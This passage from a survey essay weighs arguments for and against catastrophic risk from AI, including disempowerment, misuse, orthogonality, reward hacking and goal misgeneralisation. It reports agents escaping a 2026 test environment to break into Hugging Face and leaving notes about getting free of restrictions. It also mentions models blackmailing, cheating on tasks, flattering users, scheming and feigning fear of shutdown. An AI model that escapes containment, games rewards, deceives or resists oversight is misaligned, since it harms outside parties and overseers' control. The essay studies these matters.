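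In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, compared this process to the decline of the English aristocracy. The aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. The example shows that a powerful group can lose influence without anyone plotting against it. But their influence passed to other people, so the example does not show that humans as a whole could lose it.

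*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. This is doubtful, since people who lose their incomes are likely to protest while they can still vote, and their protests might slow AI down. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that the pressures they describe exist, but a weaker one that these pressures would prevail in every country and never reverse.

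### Who controls the persuader

Another worry is that persuasive AI would concentrate power. If influence depends on the quality of the persuader, whoever can afford the best one will have the most influence. A rich candidate for mayor could give every voter an hour of personal conversation with a patient, well-informed AI, while her rival could afford only leaflets. However, AI might become cheap enough for both candidates to do this, and their efforts might then largely cancel out.

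The influence of the companies that make the models would not cancel out so easily, because a few companies decide what their models will and won't argue for, and those choices affect all their customers. In a modest precedent from 2017, operators in China took down and altered two chatbots that had made negative remarks about the Communist Party. Barnes imagined that companies facing unwelcome regulation could go further and have their companion chatbots win users' sympathy by appearing afraid of being shut down. To an outsider this would look like the drive for self-preservation in premise 3, but the chatbots would be serving the company's aim.

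Companies do not have complete control over what their models argue for, though. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a test of whether models will attempt harmful persuasion when a user asks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced arguments for joining the terrorist group ISIS, which the company presumably did not want. The aim came from the prompt, so the result is evidence about misuse and does not show that the model had a conflicting goal. It also suggests that users will have some of the power to persuade.

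### Power without a rogue machine

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) makes a more general argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything. He thinks the basic danger is the power such systems would confer, whether humans or out-of-control machines use it. His main example is a doomsday cult that asks a superintelligent adviser for help with a biological weapon.

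Nielsen thinks the usual focus on rogue AI has led to two mistakes. People who find a machine rebellion implausible dismiss existential risk altogether. People who take a rebellion seriously often work on alignment, which makes advanced AI easier to sell and so brings dangerous capabilities closer. He argues that the risk does not depend on whether AI goes rogue, but he denies thinking that it never will or being worried only about misuse.

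This argument is more convincing for weapons than for persuasion. A single release of an engineered disease might be impossible to undo, whereas people who have fallen for propaganda can still hear the other side. Nielsen's concern can also conflict with the worry about concentrated power. If powerful AI is widely available, no company or government has a monopoly on it, but more people could do something terrible with it.

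### The trade-off between misalignment and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, examine what happens if alignment succeeds. They consider future AI that is far better than people at every kind of intellectual work. If its goals differ from those its designers intended, it might seize power for itself. If it reliably does what its controllers want, they might use it to seize power, for example by manipulating a population into willingly accepting them as leaders. They would need an obedient AI for this, because nobody can carry out a long campaign with a system that keeps pursuing something else. Making the AI more obedient would therefore lower the risk that it seizes power for itself, but might raise the risk that its controllers use it to do so.

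The trade-off depends on whose goals the system serves. A system that serves only one group gives no weight to the interests of outsiders, and members of the group can use it against them. If the group included everyone whose interests matter morally, there would be no such outsiders, so successful alignment does not necessarily increase the risk of misuse. In practice, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current alignment techniques probably do increase it. These techniques give developers fine control over a model's behaviour, which a developer, or a government that coerces one, can use for bad purposes.

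Alignment can be static or dynamic. A statically aligned system adopts its controllers' current goals and keeps them, while a dynamically aligned one changes its goals when theirs change. Suppose a government promises to respect term limits and later decides to ignore them. A system that had statically adopted the original aim would not help the government stay in office, but a dynamically aligned one would. But static alignment can become misalignment whenever people change their minds for good reasons.

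AI could be built to resist misuse, but a system that refuses to let people redirect it may also refuse when they are trying to correct a mistake. Alignment could also succeed only in part, producing a system that is obedient enough to be useful to a criminal but doesn't reliably refuse him.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about measures that could reduce both risks, such as slowing the race between developers and requiring independent risk assessments before release. They accept that their conclusion is speculative and that they examined only a few techniques. The trade-off also doesn't establish which risk is larger. If misaligned AI would almost certainly take over, accepting some extra risk of misuse could still be the better choice.

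### Can people outlast a human manipulator?

People who fear conflicting goals can reply that a human manipulator is less dangerous than an AI because others can oppose him and will probably outlive him. Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'* quotes Musk saying in a 2018 documentary that an evil human dictator will at least die, while an AI would live forever.

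This reassurance may not apply to a ruler who has very advanced AI. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that such AI could preserve a detailed record of someone's values and run institutions that pursued them for millions of years. A dictator's death would then change very little. They claim that this would be technically feasible, not that it is likely. Musk's point still holds for a demagogue who has only a good chatbot.

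People's ability to oppose the ruler depends on how much he needs them. In an online discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one participant argued that almost no competent person wants human extinction, and that people living under a tyrant still have some chance of a better future. Another replied that past tyrants held back partly because they needed other people's cooperation. A ruler with AI workers and soldiers would need much less cooperation.

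*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) questions whether rule by a human would be better than rule by an AI. Davidson points out that developers train AI systems to be kind and honest, whereas a person willing to seize the world is probably more ruthless than average and may be vengeful or sadistic. But the training of an AI that seized power would have failed in at least one important respect, and we know less about what it might value. Future training may also reward getting tasks done more than kindness. Davidson leans towards thinking the human would be worse, though he calls his essay a rough research note. His comparison is too uncertain to settle the matter, but it shows that a human takeover is not necessarily the safer outcome.

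### What the view concedes and denies

Those who hold this view agree that AI could influence people enough to matter, often without their noticing, and that the damage could be permanent. They deny that the AI must have goals that conflict with ours or seek power for itself to cause such damage. Evidence that AI systems reliably obey their users would therefore weaken the original argument but would do little to reassure Nielsen or Kulveit and colleagues.

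An AI that resists correction would help to explain why people could not regain control after losing it. An argument without premise 3 needs something else to make the loss permanent, such as a ruler's automated institutions or competition that is too risky for anyone to leave. The two dangers could also occur together. If persuasion tools had already weakened a society's reasoning, people would be slower to notice an AI system with a hidden goal.

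## The view that the argument fails or proves too little

Nielsen, Kulveit and the others who don't rely on premises 2 and 3 still think AI could cause a catastrophe. Other critics doubt that a catastrophe will happen, or that anyone has given good reasons to expect one. Most of these critics expect familiar problems, such as accidents, fraud and lost jobs, and think people can deal with them much as they dealt with those caused by earlier technologies.

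### Capability without power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or a technical breakthrough. The term doesn't imply that AI will matter little, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

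Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans barely differ biologically from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools give them the power to change the planet's climate. AI could therefore become far more capable without becoming powerful, as long as people did not give it access to money and machinery or let it make decisions. Those who fear superintelligence tend to assume that very capable AI will get power, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep rising, and want to prevent it from leading to power.

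They think this is feasible because organisations are slow to adopt technology where mistakes can do serious harm. For example, the company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases, partly because it had learned to rely on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Less critical uses also spread slowly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5% of working hours. Electric power took nearly 40 years to raise measured productivity, because factories had to change their whole layout to benefit from it.

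An AI system would therefore have to behave well in small matters before anyone trusted it with large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system that only pretended to behave well would be harder to catch, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem. Developers can test for it, monitor systems in use and limit what each one can access, with help from AI.

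They challenge premise 4 by predicting that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They point out that subjects in persuasion tests often have little at stake. In some tests, people only report whether they believe a claim, and in one they were asked to donate a £20 bonus to charity. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier also argues that people are harder to fool than is commonly thought. If they are right, an AI might change millions of people's opinions and still fail to get an engineer to do something she knows is dangerous.

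However, a manipulator would try to hide what it is doing from the person it manipulates. In Bengio and colleagues' example, a dictator builds data centres because he thinks they serve his interests. He would still build them even if Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction were true.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, replied at length in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. While hospitals were still cautious about sepsis tools, individual doctors were already using ChatGPT, and in one study 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions. In another, AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The paper adds that the companies that make AI can adopt it fastest, since they know how to use it and face little regulation.

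The group also sees no reason why persuasion or forecasting should stop improving at the human level. It suggests that an observer in 1980 would have named professional pundits as the best possible forecasters of world events. Researchers then found amateurs who did better, and later found ways of combining forecasts that did better still.

These adoption figures do not show that anyone has given up control, because a doctor who consults a chatbot still chooses the treatment. But they are a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor on manipulation, because a system that advises most doctors, lawyers and officials can influence their decisions before any institution has formally given it power. *AI as Normal Technology* is more convincing about AI that runs a power station than about AI that gives advice. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, adds that a gradual start does not mean the later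 effects will be gradual. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said he still expects the transformation to take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project answers that people often have to act before such research is finished. In early March 2020, for example, some commentators thought a coronavirus pandemic was too speculative to worry about because it depended on unproven assumptions.

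### The charge that nothing could refute the argument

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), founders of the AI company Mechanize, object to the way proponents argue, specifically in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They say that if today's training methods give AI systems alien goals, today's models should show some sign of it. Yet millions of people use these models every day, in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting against humanity.

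Yudkowsky and Soares respond that a model trained to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever its goals are. Barnett and colleagues say that the same reasoning could be used to suspect that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares treat bad behaviour as support for their theory. The book's online supplement lists cases of AI models blackmailing people in tests, cheating on programming tasks and flattering users. Barnett and colleagues think these look like human failings, which suggests that the models have picked up human motives rather than alien ones.

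The rule they are appealing to can be shown with numbers. Suppose one theory gives an 80% chance that testers will catch a model scheming by a certain date, and a rival theory gives 40%. If testers catch one, the odds in favour of the first theory double, because 80 divided by 40 is 2. If they catch none, the odds fall to a third of what they were, because the theories gave that result chances of 20% and 60%. So anyone who counts a bad result as strong support for a theory has to count a good result as some evidence against it.

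One reader, replying to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that some dangers will appear only in very capable systems, so a logical argument may be all we can have in advance. S.K., who annotated the essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that no existing model could survive without people, so none would gain anything by attacking them. This is a good reason to give little weight to the absence of attacks so far, but anyone who accepts it should also be cautious about treating current models' misbehaviour as a sign of a future takeover.

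The sceptics have a similar difficulty. Two people may both expect superhuman AI with goals of its own and disagree only about whether it will turn on us. If they predict the same events until the last moment, any evidence that fails to support the pessimist also fails to support the optimist. Barnett and colleagues do better because they have a positive reason for optimism. Companies released one model after another and fixed the problems they found, and the models became far easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

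They also reject the comparison with natural selection. Evolution could shape our motives only through our genes, which contain none of what a person learns in a lifetime. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI models, directly adjusts all the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so they think it resembles upbringing more than evolution. Someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. S.K. replies that societies have also condemned extramarital sex, with less success. This suggests that training, like upbringing, may teach a rule without preventing it from being broken when the temptation is strong enough.

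Yudkowsky and Soares think gradual improvement will fail because developers get only one try with the first system strong enough to defeat humanity. Barnett and colleagues answer that there are many stages between powerless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for instance, would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the same book, Kraus (2025) also finds that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a sharp divide between systems that could defeat humanity and those that could not. He doesn't think this proves the sceptics right, since even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

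The charge is strongest against particular proponents. Karnofsky, for example, expects the safety record to improve whether AI systems become honest or merely get better at hiding their dishonesty. The charge is weaker against the six premises, because researchers can test several of them on existing systems. They can measure how much a model changes people's minds, whether it deceives people without being told to, and how often those people notice. If models kept failing to persuade people, or to deceive them undetected, even as they became more capable, the argument would be seriously weakened.

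### Gaps in the basic argument

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, is a more sympathetic critic. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she lists places where the usual argument skips a step, and notes that it may be possible to fill some of the gaps.

One gap concerns goals. Some versions of the argument have in mind a utility maximiser, a system that gives every outcome a score U and always takes the action with the highest expected score:

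expected score of an action = the sum, over all outcomes, of P(outcome given the action) × U(outcome)

A system that maximises a utility function has, for many such functions, a reason to control anything that could raise its score even slightly. But a system can steer towards a goal without being a maximiser. A thermostat does so in a very limited way, and Grace imagines an AI that tries to make Walmart profitable by planning and forecasting as a good manager would. It never considers seizing the world, because that is not among the kinds of behaviour it learned. Companies might well prefer such a system, since employers tend to like staff who follow rules predictably. Premise 1 is true of both kinds of system, but premise 3 is much more plausible for the maximiser.

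Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, makes the related claim that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. In his view, humans have that drive because they evolved as social animals, and engineers have no need to build it into a machine. The usual reply is that an AI could seek power without enjoying it, because power is useful for almost any goal. Grace answers that ruling the universe would help her a little in finding romance, but she does not try because it would take an absurd amount of effort. An AI would find it easier, but nobody has shown that it would be easy enough to be worth the effort. The philosophers David Thorstad and J. Dmitri Gallow have also criticised the step from having goals to seeking power.

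The argument also doesn't establish how different an AI's values would have to be from ours to be dangerous. People's values differ too, and we do not usually think that a future shaped by somebody else's values would be as bad as extinction. Yudkowsky warned that leaving a single value out of an AI's goals, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace compares this to leaving the nose off a face, which a child drawing from memory might do but a system trained on a huge number of photographs hardly ever does. If AI learns values as well as it learns faces, the remaining differences may be harmless.

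She makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and pretends to share our values until it is free to act. This exception is the central case in the argument about manipulation. An image generator has no reason to deceive us about noses, and we can see at once when it gets one wrong, but we have no comparable way to inspect a system's values.

Grace also questions the idea that humans dominate other animals because each of us is clever. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The American is better off because he inherits other people's discoveries and can trade with millions of people. So an AI somewhat smarter than any person need not be a match for humanity. Even with John von Neumann, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, the Manhattan Project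 took about a hundred thousand people several years.

An AI would need access to the same shared knowledge and institutions, and people could refuse it property, votes or trust. Grace concedes that AI systems would probably be better than humans at absorbing information and coordinating with each other. She describes a world of very persuasive AI systems that keep asking for power on the grounds that they are an oppressed minority. They fail mainly because everyone knows what they are after, a protection that disappears if premise 5 is true.

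Finally, Grace points out that much of the argument also applies to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from ours and can do far more than any individual, yet we do not expect them to exterminate us. An obvious reply is that corporations consist of people, who can leak documents or refuse orders. Grace answers that the argument should then mention this difference and explain why it is decisive. Kulveit and colleagues try to do this by arguing that institutions serve us largely because they need us.

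Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she does not see why anyone would consider it overwhelmingly likely. Her list is therefore a much bigger problem for Yudkowsky and Soares than for Carlsmith, whose 5% estimate already allows for most of these doubts.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

These objections all predate July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped the test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), hundreds of agents took part, looking for information about how the test was scored. Reports of other incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic followed.

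Several critics denied that this incident supported the fear of AI takeover. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, from the security company Recorded Future, blamed poor governance and warned against inflated claims. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) took the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for accidents that are almost bound to happen in complex, tightly connected systems. That diagnosis is not very reassuring, since Perrow concluded that some such systems, including nuclear power, should be abandoned.

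Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objected to describing software as though it were a person. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* likewise found little evidence that the agents had acted of their own volition, though it noted that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. This objection does not affect the six premises, because having a goal in their sense does not require volition. Blaming governance does not refute them either, because OpenAI may have had weak safeguards and its agents may also have pursued something nobody wanted them to.

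The break-in does weaken some of the sceptical case. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment rather than development, and that early tests would expose bad behaviour before it could do much harm, but here the test itself harmed an outside company. The long improvement in controllability that Barnett and colleagues describe also looks less dependable. Grace's point that individual cleverness achieves little is no longer very reassuring, because the agents worked together in large numbers.

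Kraus found it unrealistic that the authorities in the Sable story blame human hackers for an AI's attacks. When Hugging Face reported the July break-in to the FBI, it did not know whether a person or an AI was responsible. But the source was identified within weeks, while Sable stays hidden for years.

The incident does not refute other parts of the sceptical case. Agents that break rules to learn how a test is scored are cheating. This is called reward hacking, and Barnett and colleagues had already named it as one of the more plausible risks. Taking over the world would require much more, and the agents did not have to persuade anyone, so the incident provides little evidence about premise 4. It also provides little evidence about how fast hospitals or governments will hand decisions to AI.

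Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* criticises people who dismiss such incidents. It quotes a Reuters report that one OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, about getting free of the company's restrictions. If the report is accurate, the notes are better evidence for premise 3 than the break-in, because the agent was preparing for something beyond its current task. Reuters relied on three unnamed people and could not establish a link between the notes and the attack.

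Some security researchers also rejected the larger predictions that followed. In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet within 6 to 12 months. The Los Angeles Times reported that experts told the Associated Press this was far-fetched because the internet is so divided. In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the doomsday scenarios "sci-fi". His expertise in computer security gives his doubts some weight when the scenario is a cyberattack, but it is less help in judging whether an AI could manipulate a government.

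### Distraction and self-interest

Guerrero-Saade added that AI companies find such scenarios tempting because they help with recruitment. Critics have long suspected that talk of extinction benefits the companies or distracts from present harms. O'Shaughnessy (2023), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warned that excitement about superintelligence could lead to misguided policy, and noted that OpenAI itself advertised future systems with "power beyond any technology yet created". Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill each other.

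The AI Futures Project replies that present harms get most of the research. It says that papers on bias, fairness and similar problems outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. It also counts more than 400 people working on such problems at Microsoft alone, and roughly estimates that 125 people work on extinction risk across all companies. These figures are good evidence against the claim that fear of extinction has taken over research. They do not measure attention from politicians or newspapers, which gave extinction a great deal of coverage in September 2026.

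The amount of attention given to AI's dangers is not always fixed. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, took the summer's incidents as a reason to regulate AI aggressively, and some rules would help with both kinds of danger. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project both support more transparency. They disagree about measures that keep powerful AI in few hands. Narayanan and Kapoor think these measures might help to contain a superintelligence but would concentrate power and make society less resilient. The AI Futures Project replies that it mainly wants rules for large companies and treaties between countries, which would also limit corporate power. This policy conflict is a more serious problem than distraction, because governments will sometimes have to choose.

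The accusation of self-interest is hard to test. Some critics say the companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. Breakthrough Journal reports a different suspicion, that they want a slowdown because they can no longer afford the race. If a company's warnings count as advertising when it speeds up and as cost-cutting when it slows down, nothing it does could disprove the accusation. Jacob Coxon also gave up a job at Anthropic to say that the companies were "gambling with our lives", and Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI had said anything. The sceptics have interests too, since Barnett and colleagues run an AI company and Jensen Huang sells the chips.

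A speaker's motive is a reason to want evidence from someone else, though it cannot show that a claim is false. An objection based on motive is therefore strongest where only the company can check its own claims, as with Anthropic's figures on how fast it is improving its models.

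## Would a capable system's goals conflict with ours?

Presumably no AI company wants to build a system that works against its users, so premise 2 needs an explanation of how a system's goals could conflict with ours when nobody intends it. Proponents usually start with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. They then argue that today's training methods could easily produce a system with a bad goal. The first claim, which is only about what is possible, is much easier to defend than the second.

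### What the orthogonality thesis establishes

A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictured intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, on which nearly every point represents a system that could exist. For example, a highly intelligent system might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allowed a few exceptions: a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system that strongly wanted to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

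Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still plan very well. Bostrom's argument requires only that kind of skill, because a system that plans well can have a large effect on the world even if its goal is foolish.

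The orthogonality thesis is a good answer to the assumption that a clever machine must also be kind, but it doesn't show how likely an unkind one is. A skilled surgeon could also want her patients to die, but hospitals rarely employ such a surgeon because of the way people become surgeons. Bostrom added in a footnote that he was describing what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be hard in practice. Armstrong defended a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, but he too argued mainly that superintelligent systems with essentially arbitrary goals could exist.

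*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people often move from this modest claim to a much stronger one, that intelligence and goals have no statistical relationship. In a small poll for the post, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that there was little or no relationship. When the poll used different wording, 10 of 13 chose descriptions of only what is possible, so the misunderstanding may be less common than the first result suggests.

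The post also lists reasons why intelligence and acceptable goals might go together in practice. Nearly all developers want AI that is compatible with human life. If such systems are about as easy to build as any others, most advanced AI will be of that kind. Some abilities might be hard to develop without the matching motives. For example, a system might be unable to predict how people treat each other without acquiring some sense of social responsibility.

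*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the separation of intelligence from values highly unrealistic, both biologically and psychologically. This may be true of animals, whose abilities and desires evolved together, but developers choose what to reward an AI system for. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets the thesis more cautiously, to mean that making a system very intelligent does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare. On this reading, the thesis is a reason to look at how developers train their systems, but it does not establish how likely a conflict is.

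### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis in Bostrom's sense but deny that it supports fears about superintelligence. They reduce the usual argument to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. In their view, the first premise is about general intelligence, meaning a system that surpasses humans at virtually every kind of thinking, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at achieving a given goal. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

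Müller and Cannon do not think that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout would help the argument. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so a system with general intelligence should be able to do the same. A system with purely instrumental intelligence would never think about anything outside its task. A chess program threatens no one, because it knows nothing about electricity or the people who could switch it off. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about such things. They ask why a system that could do this would never ask itself whether winning at chess was worth the effort. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that, according to proponents, could realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, but could not realise that some things matter more than winning.

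In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replied that the program could consider both ideas but would accept only one. If it cares only about winning at Go, then "better" means more wins, and by that standard nothing matters more than winning. Greater intelligence would help it avoid beliefs it has reason to think false, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If prompted to reconsider its goal, it would have to compare the alternatives by the number of games won, the only standard it has, and changing its goal would nearly always mean fewer wins. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as when a more powerful AI threatens to block the old goal unless the system adopts a new one.

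He admits that this reasoning is slightly circular, because it assumes that a system can have a fixed final goal. Müller and Cannon do not explain why a machine that reflected on its goals would arrive at ours, even though humans reflect a great deal and still disagree about what matters. Müller and Cannon concede that a highly capable system with only instrumental intelligence could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

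Their objection is weaker against the six premises than against the argument they reconstructed. Premise 1 requires planning and the skills that bring influence, and both count as instrumental intelligence. But a successful manipulator could not be as narrow as a chess program, because it would have to understand people, including what they consider right and wrong. Someone might hope that such a system would also come to care about morality.

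### Would a superintelligence be moral?

Some evidence suggests that intelligence and morality go together in humans. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that moral learning and other kinds of learning depend on each other. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. In a summary of his paper, Dung also mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazism.

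Dung answers that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from skill at moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any human without caring about anything in them. Similarly, a successful con artist knows how his victims expect an honest person to behave, and he uses that knowledge to rob them.

But people sometimes change their deepest goals after thinking about them, so Dung has to explain why a machine would not. He suggests that our final goals may be basic drives such as hunger, which we do not revise. This is not very convincing, since some people have starved themselves to death for a cause. His better reply is that humans and AI systems are very different, and that a process unrelated to a system's reasoning may determine its goals.

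Some philosophers think morality might protect us, because a sufficiently intelligent system would discover what is right and act on it. Häggström says this would work only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act accordingly. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that objective moral truths exist. About 41% favoured moral internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgement brings some motivation to act on it. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

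Even if internalism is true, it would not make us safe. As Dung explains, it is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, an internalist would conclude only that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

A truly moral machine might also be unsafe for humans, odd as that conclusion is. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom considers the possibility that pleasure is the only thing of value. A superintelligence that acted on this might turn all available matter, including our bodies, into whatever feels the most pleasure. Bostrom proposed a compromise in which humanity would keep the Milky Way.

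### How training can produce the wrong goal

If intelligence does not determine a system's goals, they must depend on how people build it. Dung points out that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, can make a program good at pursuing almost any reward, however pointless. Some video-game programs have learned to move in circles forever because this earned points. But he leaves open whether a system could learn a wide range of real-world skills from just any reward. If only some rewards can produce such skills, we could infer something about a system's goals from its abilities.

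Training can go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. In reward hacking, a system earns a high reward by doing something its developers did not want, so the fault is in the reward. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct, but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward during training. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a program for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the program often ran past it to the end of the level, because it had learned to move right rather than to reach the coin.

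Karnofsky points out that training can reward telling people what they already believe. Suppose developers train a chatbot on 100 conversations and reward it whenever the user approves of its answer. In 95 conversations, the true answer wins approval. In the other 5, the user is attached to a false belief, and only an answer that agrees with it wins approval. A system that aims to be accurate earns 95 rewards, while one that aims to win approval earns 100, so training favours the second. This is reward hacking, because the developers wanted accuracy but rewarded approval.

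Now suppose the developers notice the problem and ask experts to judge those 5 conversations. The true answer wins approval every time, so both goals earn 100. The reward no longer favours the bad goal, but a system that already aims to win approval still gets a perfect score, so the reward doesn't push it to change. Later, when no expert is checking, it flatters a user who has a false belief. This is goal misgeneralisation, because the system has kept the wrong goal even though the reward is now correct.

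Real training makes many small adjustments to a model rather than choosing between two finished goals. The model may end up accurate about most things and flattering about a few, which would be a bad habit rather than a goal. It may also have learned to be honest before the 5 conversations came up, and a handful of rewards might not be enough to change that.

But the number of such conversations depends partly on how persuasive the system is. A poor liar would earn approval for false answers only from people who already believed them. A more persuasive system could also convince people with no strong opinion, so dishonesty might be rewarded in 20 conversations instead of 5. If so, this kind of conflict would become more common as systems became more capable.

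The conflict in this example is real but small. Five users hear what they want to hear, and nobody loses control of anything. The argument about catastrophe also requires a goal that a system could achieve much better by acting against people on a large scale.

### Counting possible goals

Some proponents think a dangerous goal is likely because dangerous goals far outnumber safe ones. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general pattern, in which we should expect an X if a space contains many more Xs than Ys and we have no strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to a superintelligent AI, the argument is that only a tiny share of the vast number of goals it could have are compatible with our survival, so its actual goal probably isn't. A related version is that many different goals would lead to good behaviour in training, and most of them are not what the developers intended.

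Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They were responding to a later report by Carlsmith on AI systems that scheme, meaning that they pretend to share our interests while planning to gain power. Carlsmith had noted that schemers could have a wide variety of goals, whereas a system that isn't scheming must have harmless ones. Belrose and Pope reply that the same kind of argument would wrongly lead us to expect trained neural networks to be nearly useless. A network could fit its training data in an enormous number of ways, most of which would fail on new data, yet trained networks usually work well on new examples.

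Counting possible goals means treating them all as equally likely. Suppose 1,000 unintended goals and one intended goal all fit the training data. If each were equally likely, the chance of getting the intended one would be about 0.1%. If training made the intended goal 10,000 times more likely than each unintended one, the chance would be about 91%. The count is the same in both cases, so to estimate the chance we also need to know how strongly training favours some goals over others.

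Some readers answered that Belrose and Pope were relying on a problem researchers had already solved. Networks often failed on new data until people developed techniques to prevent it. Nobody has a proven technique against scheming, so we might expect to encounter it before we know how to prevent it, and we may not get the chance to solve it afterwards. Also, the new examples on which networks succeed are usually similar to the old ones. The program that chased the coin, for example, did well on new levels only while the coin stayed in its usual place.

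Belrose and Pope are right that the number of possible goals is poor evidence about which one a system will have. Their example is better evidence, because it shows that training can produce something close to what people want even when countless other results are possible. But an AI system that could gain power would be in circumstances very unlike those it was trained in, and a small difference between the goal it learned and the intended one might matter there for the first time.

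### A theorem about imperfect objectives

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy try to show when a small error in an objective would lead to disaster. They study objectives that score a system only on outcomes. Developers need such objectives for problems that people do not know how to solve. For example, they could reward an AI for curing cancer without being able to describe the steps.

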